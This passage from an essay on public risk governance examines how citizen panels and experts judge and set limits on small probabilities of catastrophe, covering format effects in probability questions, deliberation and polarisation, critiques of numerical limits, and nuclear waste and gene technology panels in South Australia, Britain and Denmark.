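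The ratio between the two risks changed much less than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes in the percentage format, and half in the other format. These are medians of separate questions, so the comparison is rough. The result fits the finding by Kunreuther and colleagues that people need comparisons to make sense of small probabilities, and it suggests that a panel's ranking of risks might be more reliable than any single number it gives.

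The institute asked the graduates how likely extinction is, whereas an Australian survey of tolerable AI risk asked something closer to how likely it should be allowed to be. The same format effect could occur when people set limits, though its size might differ. People can copy a limit from a familiar activity such as driving, but the probability of extinction has no familiar equivalent. The graduates also answered online, without the witnesses and days of discussion that a panel would have.

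### Better ways to ask

Smaller format effects appear even with ordinary probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200", although all three are equal. When people compare one in 500 with one in 700, some wrongly think one in 700 is the larger risk because 700 is the larger number.

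The review recommends using the same denominator throughout. If a panel had to choose among one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million, an organiser could write them as 100, 10 and 1 in 10 million. This makes the order obvious, though the choice of denominator could still affect how large each risk seems. Schneider and colleagues therefore also suggest giving the same statistic in several formats, and stating how many people would survive as well as how many would die.

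Lay people can judge probabilities well when the questions are asked in a way that suits them. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled the information that participants saw, so the researchers knew the right answers. They found that people's statistical intuitions could be highly accurate, but that accuracy depended strongly on how the questions were asked. People did better when they used a graphical interface to show how likely they thought every possible outcome was. This task differs from choosing between one in a million and one in 10 million, but the result counts against the idea that lay people have no sense of probability.

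In 2024, Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how to elicit low probabilities. Its questions cover rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, so the answers can be checked for accuracy. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Such a test could show which formats people understand, but not what the correct limit is.

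### Whether experts do better

Sunstein's case for specialists depends on their being less prone to these errors. He argues that experts usually focus on the number of lives at stake and so pay closer attention to probability. But he also says that experts have their own biases and that regulatory agencies, like individuals, can neglect probability.

The way a probability is expressed affects professionals' judgement too. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41 per cent of the clinicians refused. When the same risk was described as a 20 per cent chance, 21 per cent refused. According to *High Stakes Decision Making*, chemical firms also treated the small probability of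 a major accident as zero before 1984, when a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people.

Officials can be just as loose with numbers about AI. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction and put the chance at about 15 per cent. By September 2024, the institute had not tried its "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew how much the wording would have changed their estimates.

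The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that they performed about equally well overall. This does not show which group is better at judging rare catastrophes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the tournament, acknowledges that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to forecast rare or unprecedented events.

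Engineers can estimate a risk better than a lay panel when they can calculate it from the failure rates of parts, as they do for aircraft. This advantage does not help them choose a limit.

### What discussion changes

Most of these experiments tested people who answered alone, without hearing evidence or having to defend their answers. Discussion could correct some of their errors but make others worse. Sunstein cites studies in which talking about an unlikely danger made people more worried, even when most of the talk consisted of trustworthy assurances that the risk was tiny. He suggests that discussion makes the danger easier to picture.

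Conflicting testimony may have a similar effect. The economist Kip Viscusi gave people two estimates of the same danger, one from government and one from industry. They gave more weight to the higher estimate, regardless of its source. On a citizens' jury, the most alarming witness might therefore have more influence than the evidence justified. An organiser could reduce this problem by having the witnesses agree on a range of estimates beforehand and asking the panel only about the limit.

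Discussion can also push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. David Schkade, Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. When the juries chose how much a company should pay as punishment, their awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had wanted beforehand. When they rated on a fixed scale how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. A risk limit resembles a money award because the X in "1 in X" has no upper bound. A panel whose members all wanted strict limits might therefore settle on a much stricter one than most of them had first preferred.

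A well-run panel has safeguards that a mock jury lacks. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people read balanced material, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for one such poll, America in One Room. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive policy proposals. This shows that discussion need not drive people apart, but the participants were rating policies and did not have to choose among tiny probabilities.

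The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament involved probabilities and offered cash prizes for useful explanations, but Karger and colleagues report that in four months of discussion neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6 per cent to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 per cent to 0.38 per cent. The gap more than halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts might have changed their minds because of news at the time. He also noted that participants debated on an online platform without moderators to guide them through their main disagreements.

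Karger suggested that people who disagree about how large a risk is might still agree on what to do about it. Similarly, two panel members who give very different odds of a disaster could both want a limit of one in a million.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

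Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent band before the event to the 60 to 80 per cent band afterwards. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The share who felt "very" or "completely" confident in their answer rose from 17 to 28 per cent.

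The result suggests that about an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates and increase their confidence. It does not show whether the new estimates were better or would last. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares was both the main speaker and an author of the study. A citizen panel would hear opposing witnesses over several days. Kestin and Soares also used "under 5%" as their lowest band, so someone who put the risk at one in 30 would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in 30 million.

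None of these studies measured whether deliberation makes people's answers more stable when the probabilities are below one in 10,000. An organiser could test this by asking half of a panel for a yearly limit and the other half for a lifetime limit, both before and after deliberation, and converting the answers to the same unit. If the two halves' limits were a hundredfold apart before deliberation and close together afterwards, the discussion would have helped.

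## The view that a number is the wrong thing to ask for

Some decision theorists and scholars of science and society think it is a mistake to ask for a numerical risk limit at all. They disagree both with people who want citizens to choose the limit and with people who would leave it to specialists. They would still object if a panel handled small probabilities well and gave the same answer in every format.

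### What people judge when they judge a risk

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein wanted to know what people mean when they call something risky. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), they asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns, swimming and nuclear power. The groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), members of a business and professional club, and experts on risk. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the least risky one.

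The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' average scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean deaths per year. The lay groups' scores followed the estimates only moderately well. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item and the club members ranked it eighth, while the experts thought it much less risky.

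Part of this gap was a disagreement about facts. Asked about a disastrous year, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had concluded that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and that the odds against it happening in the next year were about two million to one. Its death toll excludes later deaths from cancer, so it is not quite comparable with the respondents' estimates. Fear of a disaster could explain much or all of the lay view of nuclear power, but disasters play little part in most of the other 29 activities.

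The researchers also had people rate every item on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst extreme on all the undesirable characteristics. People rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar and more voluntary, and dreaded them less. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly from four things: dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the respondents' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' risk scores.

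Many of the characteristics are correlated. For example, people usually think they understand and can control the risks they take voluntarily. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of scores that rise and fall together, to reduce the nine characteristics to two factors. One separates familiar hazards from new and poorly understood ones whose harm appears late. The other separates ordinary mishaps from accidents that people dread and expect to be fatal, often for many victims at once. In his review *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic called similar factors "unknown risk" and "dread risk".

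These results count against using the same limit for every technology because, according to Fischhoff, lay people want more safety from technologies that are unfamiliar, dreaded or poorly understood by science. But the results don't show that people cannot state a limit for one technology. In an earlier study, *How safe is safe enough* (1978), 76 League members gave Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues quantitative judgements of both existing and acceptable risk. The members generally thought current risks were too high.

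A numerical limit can also reflect some of what people care about, as the Dutch nuclear limit does for large accidents. It is harder to settle whether dread should count. Fischhoff notes that a regulator might demand larger benefits from a dreaded technology because living with dread makes life worse, or might decide not to hold a technology responsible for how people feel about it. A panel that distrusts the company running a plant cannot express that distrust by setting a stricter limit, since it may not believe the company's estimate of the risk either.

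### Why no risk is acceptable by itself

In their NRC report, Fischhoff and colleagues, including the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, argue that people choose between options, not between levels of risk. Each option has benefits, costs and alternatives, and changing any of these can change the right choice. They therefore conclude that "there is no single all-purpose number that expresses 'acceptable risk' for a society".

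Fischhoff's later article uses driving as an example. A driver may accept extra danger to pass a slow car, but may also avoid danger by putting off a trip home until well after the bars have closed, because waiting is little trouble. Neither decision reveals a fixed level of risk that the driver finds acceptable. Fischhoff thought people forget this so easily that they might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk".

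Suppose a town gets its water from a reservoir whose dam has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year. If the only other source is a river that regularly gives people cholera, keeping the dam is reasonable. If a second reservoir could supply the same water at the same price, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, keeping the first dam is unreasonable. The risk from the dam is the same in both cases, so a numerical limit on that risk would either allow the dam in both or close it in both, even if the town then had to drink from the river.

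Britain's ALARP rule partly addresses this problem by keeping operators looking for safer ways to run a project. But the operator has usually chosen the project already, and may never have to ask whether the town could get its water some other way. The law can also keep alternatives out of the decision. In the vinyl chloride case, the court barred the EPA from considering the cost or feasibility of compliance when setting the acceptable risk, even though a presidential order required federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of their major regulations.

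This argument rules out a universal limit, but a panel could still set a limit for a particular dam after comparing it with the other sources of water. Fischhoff's own exchange rates are also numbers. The argument mainly affects what an organiser must show a panel, which needs to hear what the town would do without the dam before being asked what chance of failure is acceptable.

Fischhoff and colleagues also say in the NRC report that facts and values often can't be cleanly separated, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants citizens to set limits and experts to make estimates. They agree that separating the two makes these debates much clearer, but they say people's values affect which facts they look for and how they interpret them. For example, an agency that cares only about deaths may never estimate how many people an accident would drive from their homes. A panel that cared about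 lost homes would then have no estimate to compare with its limit.

### What the question settles in advance

When the public opposes a technology, officials often assume that people lack knowledge, an explanation that critics call the "deficit model". Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, asks whether such disputes are about knowledge at all, or about people's "concerns and meanings" (Wynne 2008). Someone may understand a reactor's risk and still object to who owns it, what it is for or how the government chose it. If an organiser asks a panel only for the highest acceptable probability of a meltdown, its members cannot express those objections in their answer.

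Wynne (2002), in *Risk and Environment as Legitimatory Discourses of Technology*, argues that debates about risk can serve by default as a cover for the interests that drive innovation. He thinks that even efforts to make the science of risk more open and inclusive divert attention from the harder task of making the choice of what to invent democratically accountable. Inviting citizens to set a risk limit could have the same effect, because the public would appear to have had its say without being asked whether the technology should be built.

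Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, is more concerned with what a probability hides. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, he distinguishes four kinds of incomplete knowledge. In his terms, people face *risk* when they know what could happen and can assign probabilities to it, and *uncertainty* when they know what could happen but not how probable it is. They face *ambiguity* when they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them, and *ignorance* when they have not thought of some of the outcomes. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had seemed inert and harmless, so a panel asked in 1950 to limit their dangers would probably have discussed fire and poisoning and missed the harm that mattered most.

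Nuclear power is Stirling's main example of false confidence. Models used by regulators suggested that an average reactor would release a large amount of radioactivity less than once in a million years. Since then, one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima have done so. Stirling puts the actual rate at worse than one in 4,000 reactor-years, at least 250 times the modelled rate. This is a little harsh, because a single tsunami caused all three releases at Fukushima. Counting two accidents in the roughly 20,000 reactor-years so far gives one in 10,000, which is still 100 times the modelled rate. The record also mixes reactors of very different designs, so it cannot give the risk of any one of them.

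A limit of one in a million could still have been right for those reactors, because the fault lay in the estimates. But citizens who had chosen that limit would have been told that the reactors met it. Stirling also compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy sources, and describes the results in *Keep it complex* (2010). Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet results across the 63 differed by orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. An official could therefore choose a study to suit a decision and call the decision scientific.

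Stirling accepts that probabilities can be useful for road and airline safety, familiar diseases and consumer products in normal use, where there are many past cases to count. His argument is therefore strongest for new technologies and very rare events.

Stirling's remedy is for advisers to "open up" a decision by showing how the answer changes with different assumptions and values, instead of "closing down" the debate with a single recommendation. In one project, twelve senior advisers scored six approaches to farming, from organic methods to genetically modified (GM) crops with voluntary controls, and then weighted the criteria they had used, so that a reader could see which assumptions led to which ranking. The method uses plenty of numbers but doesn't combine them into one answer for everybody. Civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy, but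 the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them.

Replacing experts with citizens does not by itself open up a decision. Stirling's *“Opening Up” and “Closing Down”* (2008) argues that a sponsor can frame public participation to justify a decision as easily as it can frame expert analysis. A government that wanted a reactor could ask a panel how safe the reactor should be and then present the answer as public consent to build it.

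### Somebody still draws a line

The most serious problem with this view is that people still take risks when no one names a limit. A town that builds a sea wall has to choose its height, which determines how often the sea will come over the top. If no public body states how much flooding is tolerable, the builder or the treasurer decides, perhaps without realizing it. Likewise, a company that starts up a plant with a one in 5,000 yearly chance of disaster has treated that risk as acceptable, even if scholars object to the term.

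Fischhoff has doubts about a single level, but he describes what people hope to gain from one. Engineers would have a clear target, and the public could judge how well the regulator was protecting them without understanding how the plant worked. A list of diverse perspectives gives the public a much weaker basis for holding anyone accountable.

Stirling replies that officials can still make firm decisions, possibly more efficiently, if expert committees stop negotiating a false consensus and record why their members disagree. He points to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. The example also supports those who want a number, because the committee still sets a single interest rate. But the committee can change a rate that turns out badly at a later meeting, while a regulator may discover that a catastrophe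 limit was too loose only after the catastrophe.

Regulators can also set a limit by banning a technology, delaying it or requiring a particular design. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is a strict limit that contains no probability. Such rules still leave some risk, and a regulator who never estimates it cannot tell whether one rule protects people a thousand times better than another. The need for a limit is therefore a good reason for regulators to use numbers at some stage, but a weaker reason to make a number the first or only thing a panel has to supply.

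### What panels should do if the view is right

If this view is right, panels that can answer freely will mostly write about conditions and trust. They will want to know who runs the facility, who inspects it, who benefits, and whether a later government could reverse the decision. They may also reject the question or ask for options that the sponsor left out. Fischhoff also expected people to care as much about how officials make a decision as about what they decide, and he considered this legitimate.

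Wynne found something similar among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where the government restricted sales of their sheep after fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills in 1986. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, he starts from the idea that people's use of scientific advice depends mainly on how far they trust the institutions that give it, and he argues that this trust depends on their social relationships and identities. The farmers' livelihoods were at stake, so they may have paid more attention to how officials behaved than a randomly chosen panel would. But a South Australian jury on nuclear waste, whose members mostly had no such stake, also gave distrust of government among its reasons.

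A panel report full of conditions is only modest evidence for the view, because organisers usually ask panels for recommendations in prose and seldom offer them a probability to consider. Stronger evidence would come from a panel that was offered a numerical limit, declined to use it and explained why. A panel that debated how strict such a limit should be and gave reasons for its choice would count against the view, particularly if its members had also been free to discuss alternatives and whom they trusted.

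## What citizen panels on nuclear waste concluded

In 2016 South Australia asked a citizen panel whether the state should take other countries' nuclear waste. The question's wording let members answer with conditions, a number or a refusal. The state hoped to make money from the waste, and a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) had recommended in May that it pursue the idea. *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*, a campaigner's account in The Ecologist, puts the plan at 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste.

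### South Australia's two juries

The state government first convened a jury of about 50 people, who spent four days choosing which parts of the commission's report everyone needed to discuss. Officials then held more than 200 public sessions across the state. A second jury of about 350, far larger than most citizens' juries, met for six days over three weekends in October and November. According to World Nuclear News, in *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*, the second jury was asked under what circumstances, "if any", the state could "pursue the opportunity" to store and dispose of foreign waste. The words "if any" allowed a refusal, but "opportunity", taken from the commission's own recommendation, presented the plan favourably.

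Two thirds of the jurors did not want the state to pursue the plan "under any circumstances", while the other third would go ahead under certain conditions. The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists the concerns in the jury's 50-page report as economics, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016) says the report also showed a lack of faith in the commission's whole concept.

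Only the concern about safety bears directly on the probability of an accident. A juror with this concern could have thought the commission had underestimated the chance of a leak, or could have accepted the estimate and still found it too high, which would be applying a limit. The vote would have been the same in either case. The question did not ask how probable a leak or a transport accident could be before jurors would refuse the waste. Such a figure would have been most useful to the third of jurors who would proceed under some circumstances, because they could have made it a condition, such as "only if the yearly chance of a fatal release is below one in a million."

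The jurors had the commission's report and heard from witnesses. Linksunten's *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?*, a post on an activist site, reports that observers said many passionate statements had moved jurors, and that the jury's report quoted Keith Peters from Yalata, an Aboriginal community: "Any damage to the environment is damage to spirit and body". Peters was describing what counts as harm, which someone has to decide before attaching a probability to it, even if Sunstein might see probability neglect in a jury moved by such a statement. A limit on deaths per year would leave out the harm Peters had in mind.

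People on both sides complained about the process. World Nuclear News, in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, objected that the second jury was not really random, because selection was weighted towards people who had opted in. If opponents of nuclear waste were keener to volunteer, the two-thirds majority overstates opposition in the state. The Ecologist's writer thought the government had set up the jury to manufacture support for the plan. Whatever the organisers hoped for, the result makes it hard to believe that they controlled the jury's conclusion.

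Jay Weatherill, the state's premier, at first treated the question as open, saying that he had to consider all community views and describing the result as the jurors' "present view" of the proposal in its current form. Nick G. (2016), in *Nuclear waste dump*, a hostile blog post, replied that "under any circumstances" also covered the future. The head of the organisation that designed the jury process said the government had stopped listening. Within about a week, the leader of the opposition Liberal Party called the plan dead, and the head of the business group Business SA said that the Liberals and the jury had killed it. Linksunten reports that after months of uncertainty Weatherill also called it "dead" and said his party would not pursue it in government. Both the jury and the loss of support from the other main party helped to stop the plan.

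### The British panel of 1999

South Australians could avoid the risk by refusing the nuclear waste. But Britain had been producing its own for about 50 years, so a panel there had to choose where to put it.

Officials had already tried to settle the matter with technical evidence. Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste company, wanted to build an underground laboratory near Sellafield, in north-west England, as a step towards a deep repository. Mathieson (2000), in *Status of the UK Programme for Management of Radioactive Waste*, a paper from Nirex, says early investigations showed that the site had the potential to meet the regulator's safety target. The government refused permission in 1997 because it was concerned about the laboratory's effect on the surroundings and the way Nirex had chosen the site, and thought Nirex had applied too early. Mathieson thinks part of the trouble was that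 nobody had made clear what test the project had to pass at each decision. However, Helen Wallace, a scientist at Greenpeace, writes in *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* (2001) that the evidence showed the repository would leak.

In May 1999 the UK Centre for Economic and Environmental Development, a charity, held a consensus conference on nuclear waste, with money from Nirex and public bodies. The panel's 15 lay members came from different regions and educational backgrounds, and their final meeting in London lasted four days. The government reprinted their ten overall conclusions in a consultation paper, *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely* (2001). None of them contains a numerical limit on risk.

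The panel wanted the waste stored underground, in a form that people could monitor and retrieve. It wanted a neutral body to choose the site by published criteria, and random checks on everyone who handled the waste. It did not oppose nuclear power in principle, but it opposed any expansion until there was an adequate way to deal with the waste, and it opposed new contracts to reprocess foreign fuel. It also wrote that "Cost cannot be an issue". An official would struggle to turn that sentence into a limit, because a regulator who took it literally could never let an operator stop reducing the risk. ALARP, by contrast, takes cost into account.

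The panel wanted the waste to be retrievable so that a later generation could remove it if the engineers' estimate of leakage proved wrong. Cartlidge (1999), in *The public enters the nuclear debate*, explains that the panel disagreed on this point with a House of Lords committee, which had recommended deep disposal in stages. The panel saw underground storage as an interim measure until science could make the waste harmless. But keeping a store open also carries risks. Specialists who later advised the government gave intermediate-level waste a lower score for short-term safety if the repository stayed open. The panel did not specify in its ten conclusions how much extra danger people should accept in return for the option of retrieval.

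Members did reason from at least one quantity, the length of time the waste stays dangerous. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, one witness persuaded them that transmutation, which turns long-lived radioactive atoms into shorter-lived ones, could cut that time from hundreds of thousands of years to hundreds. They called for intensive research on it, against the advice of an anti-nuclear witness. A limit on yearly risk does not reflect how long the danger lasts. If a store has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of a leak is about 0.03 per cent over 300 years but nearly 10 per cent over 100,000 years.

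Wallace's main complaint is about how the panel's task was framed. The organisers told members that they could ask what they liked and need not agree, but members told her afterwards that they had felt responsible for finding a joint solution to the waste that already existed. She thinks this favoured the nuclear industry because it pushed aside the question of whether to go on making waste. She adds that the briefing weekend included nobody who questioned reprocessing, after one participant dropped out. All three consultants who gave evidence on the future of nuclear power supported it, because the panel had avoided campaigners on both sides and chosen people it took to be independent. Greenpeace had a position to defend, but this last point is worrying for anyone who wants a panel to set a limit, because members who choose their own witnesses can still end up hearing one side.

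Michael Meacher, then the environment minister, said he agreed with the panel that waste should be underground, monitorable and retrievable. A member of the House of Lords who sat on the organising charity's board called the panel's conclusions "carefully argued and thorough" (Hansard, 1999). In July 2002 the government announced an independent Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM). According to teaching material from The Open University, the committee originated in a key recommendation of the panel.

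### Citizens' values and specialists' scores

CoRWM came closer than either of the earlier exercises to getting citizens to give numbers. It began work in November 2003 and had to recommend what Britain should do with its more radioactive waste. It recruited four citizen panels of 12 to 16 people, one each in Scotland, Wales, northern England and southern England. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how panel members first discussed what mattered to them. They then spent a day questioning four or five specialists with differing views, and discussed the harder ethical problems at a later meeting.

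The Committee divided the work much as advocates of citizen-set limits would. About 70 specialists scored 14 options from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) on matters such as safety, security and flexibility. The Committee's own members then gave each criterion a weight, after studying what the panels and other members of the public thought important. Each option's total is a weighted sum:

Total = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … 

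In this method, a criterion's weight measures how much the difference between the best and worst scores on it matters, not how important the criterion is in general. A car buyer who cares a lot about money should still give price a small weight if every car on the list costs about the same. The panels weighted the criteria this way, judging how far apart the best and worst options were on each one and how much that gap mattered.

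The table gives the Committee's weights in per cent, beside those it used to test the result against the views of environmental groups.

| Criterion | Committee | Environmental groups' test |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
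| Ease of implementation | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity (effects on local surroundings) | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Social and economic effects | 0.9 | 0.6 |

These weights are exchange rates, like the ones Fischhoff wanted from his citizen commissions. With the Committee's weights, an option needs to gain about 1.5 points on flexibility to offset losing one point on public safety (23.3 ÷ 16.0). With the environmental groups' weights, it needs to gain only one.

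That is also why the weights are not a risk limit. In a weighted sum, a good score on one criterion can always compensate for a bad score on another, so no level of danger rules an option out by itself, as a limit would. To get a limit from this exercise, CoRWM would have had to ask the panels for a safety score below which an option would be rejected, however flexible it was, and the specialists would have had to say what probability of harm that score represented.

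The calculation also covered only the first 300 years, because regulators were unlikely to believe that anyone could guarantee control of a surface store for longer. Spent fuel takes around 300,000 years to become no more radioactive than the uranium ore it came from. The calculation therefore left out the risk of a leak in the far future, which is the danger most like a rare catastrophe. CoRWM dealt with that risk separately, through scientific reviews and discussion.

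The exact weights, which reflected the citizens' values, made very little difference in the main comparison, for high-level waste. Deep underground disposal scored higher than long-term storage even when the Committee made large changes to single weights. In the environmental groups' test, which also lowered some of the specialists' scores, deep disposal still came first, but underground stores near the existing sites were extremely close behind. For uranium, small changes in the weights for flexibility and the burden on future generations would have put storage ahead. Citizens can leave their values fairly vague when one option is well ahead, but a risk limit also has to work when the options are close.

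The panels put cost last of eleven criteria, which is similar to the 1999 panel's remark about money. They also gave more importance to flexibility and the burden on future generations than did 1,305 school students and the 568 groups that used a printed discussion guide. CoRWM suggests that those participants had less opportunity to deliberate on these two criteria. That is possible, but the gap could also have arisen because the students were younger and the groups had organised themselves, or because both answered in a different format.

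The specialists' scores also reflected value judgments. The specialists assumed that burying waste lightens the burden on later generations, but at least one Committee member thought a failed repository could itself be a burden. Few scientists from environmental groups were available for the safety workshop, and the Committee admits that this may have increased agreement among the specialists.

After discussing the ethics and considering the options as a whole, the panels clearly favoured forms of deep disposal. The Committee recommended the same, with safe storage in the meantime and sites only in communities willing to take part. It regarded the citizens' role as advisory and left the decision to elected government.

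### What "under any circumstances" could mean

Two thirds of the South Australian jurors refused the waste, but their arguments about economics make it less likely that the jury as a whole wanted a risk limit of zero. A juror who would accept no risk at all had no need to argue about economics. A zero limit is still possible, because people do add reasons for a conclusion they have already reached. Such a limit would amount to a ban, since no waste facility could meet it. It would also forbid much smaller dangers, such as the radioactive sources that hospitals keep, unless a juror had some reason to treat foreign waste differently. Peters's statement that any damage to the environment is damage to spirit and body does fit a zero limit.

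Many jurors may instead have been rejecting the deal they were offered. At an exchange rate like those in Fischhoff's plan, say $1,000 a year for a one-in-100,000 yearly risk of death, a juror who expected to gain $100 a year from the waste would accept a yearly risk of one in a million. If she doubted the economic forecast and expected to gain nothing, her limit would be zero, but a better deal would raise it.

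The 1999 British panel gives some support to this reading. It accepted a store for existing waste but opposed new reprocessing contracts and, for now, new nuclear power. The options available explain this difference better than a fixed limit on risk would, because Britain could avoid making more waste but had to put its existing waste somewhere. South Australia's jury had the option of taking no foreign waste, so it may have been no more cautious than the British panels.

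Distrust of the proposer would lead to a refusal in another way. A juror might be willing to accept a yearly risk of one in 100,000, and the government might put the risk from its facility at one in 10 million, a hundred times lower. But if she thinks the government could be understating the risk a thousandfold, she has to allow for one in 10,000, and she votes no. She might accept the facility if it were independently inspected, or a riskier one from an operator she trusted, so recording her vote as a limit of zero would misstate her tolerance for risk.

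Some jurors may have refused because Aboriginal people had not consented. Without that consent, the size of the risk would not have mattered to these jurors.

The reported concerns fit distrust and a refusal to bargain better than a risk limit of zero, but they don't show how many jurors held each view. By referring to the proposal "in its current form", Weatherill implied that better terms might change the jury's answer. That reading was convenient for him and is hard to reconcile with the wording that two thirds of the jury had chosen. Still, people who say "never" to an offer sometimes mean that they can't imagine acceptable terms from the person making it.

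An organiser could have found out whether refusal meant a limit of zero by asking the jurors who refused whether they would change their minds if the payment doubled, if a body they trusted ran the site, if the Aboriginal communities concerned agreed, or if the risk were a thousand times lower. Only someone who said no to all four would come close to having a limit of zero. Recording the others as zeros would make any average of the jurors' limits too low. The organiser could then ask those who changed their minds at the lower risk for a number.

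## What citizen panels on gene technology and climate concluded

Neither the gene technology panels nor the climate panels set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. When citizen panels began to discuss gene technology in the late 1980s, they mostly asked for regulators, labels and delays. Engineers can roughly estimate how often a nuclear waste store might leak, but nobody could then estimate the risk of an altered crop spreading into the wild, because there were no past accidents to count and no parts with known failure rates. The climate panels worked with degrees and percentages, since they had something more definite to discuss. By 2009, when about 4,000 people in 38 countries voted on how much warming to allow, governments had spent years discussing a limit of 2 °C.

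### Gene technology from 1987 to 1999

The Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Participedia, an online record of public participation projects, lists more than 20 such conferences up to 2011. The 1987 lay panel opposed public funding for the genetic engineering of animals, and the Danish parliament left that work out of its first biotechnology research programme. A panel can reach such a decision without knowing how probable an accident is. Refusing to fund a whole class of experiments avoids their risks but also gives up their benefits, and a later parliament can reverse the decision. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* describes a 1995 panel that considered a similarly broad question, whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all.

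Britain held its first national consensus conference in 1994, on plant biotechnology. The Science Museum in London and a public research council advertised for volunteers and chose 16 at random from the 400 who replied, The Independent reported. They included a retired engineer, a student taking A-levels, a pilot and a road sweeper, according to The Open University's *Consensus conferences*. Times Higher Education reported that the panel spent two weekends producing seven questions, then debated them for three days in front of the public and the media. One question members had in mind was "Why do we need this new technology?" This fits Fischhoff's view that people could not judge a risk without knowing the benefits and the alternatives. The panel gave plant biotechnology qualified support and wanted stronger regulation and clear labels on food.

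In March 1999, the Australian Museum organised a conference on gene technology in food. It chose 14 people who knew little about the subject, which The Sydney Morning Herald explained was a condition of joining such a panel. They studied a briefing paper, spent two weekends preparing questions and cross-examined 13 expert witnesses in Canberra. They then had one night to write a report on eight issues, and looked for points they could all agree on.

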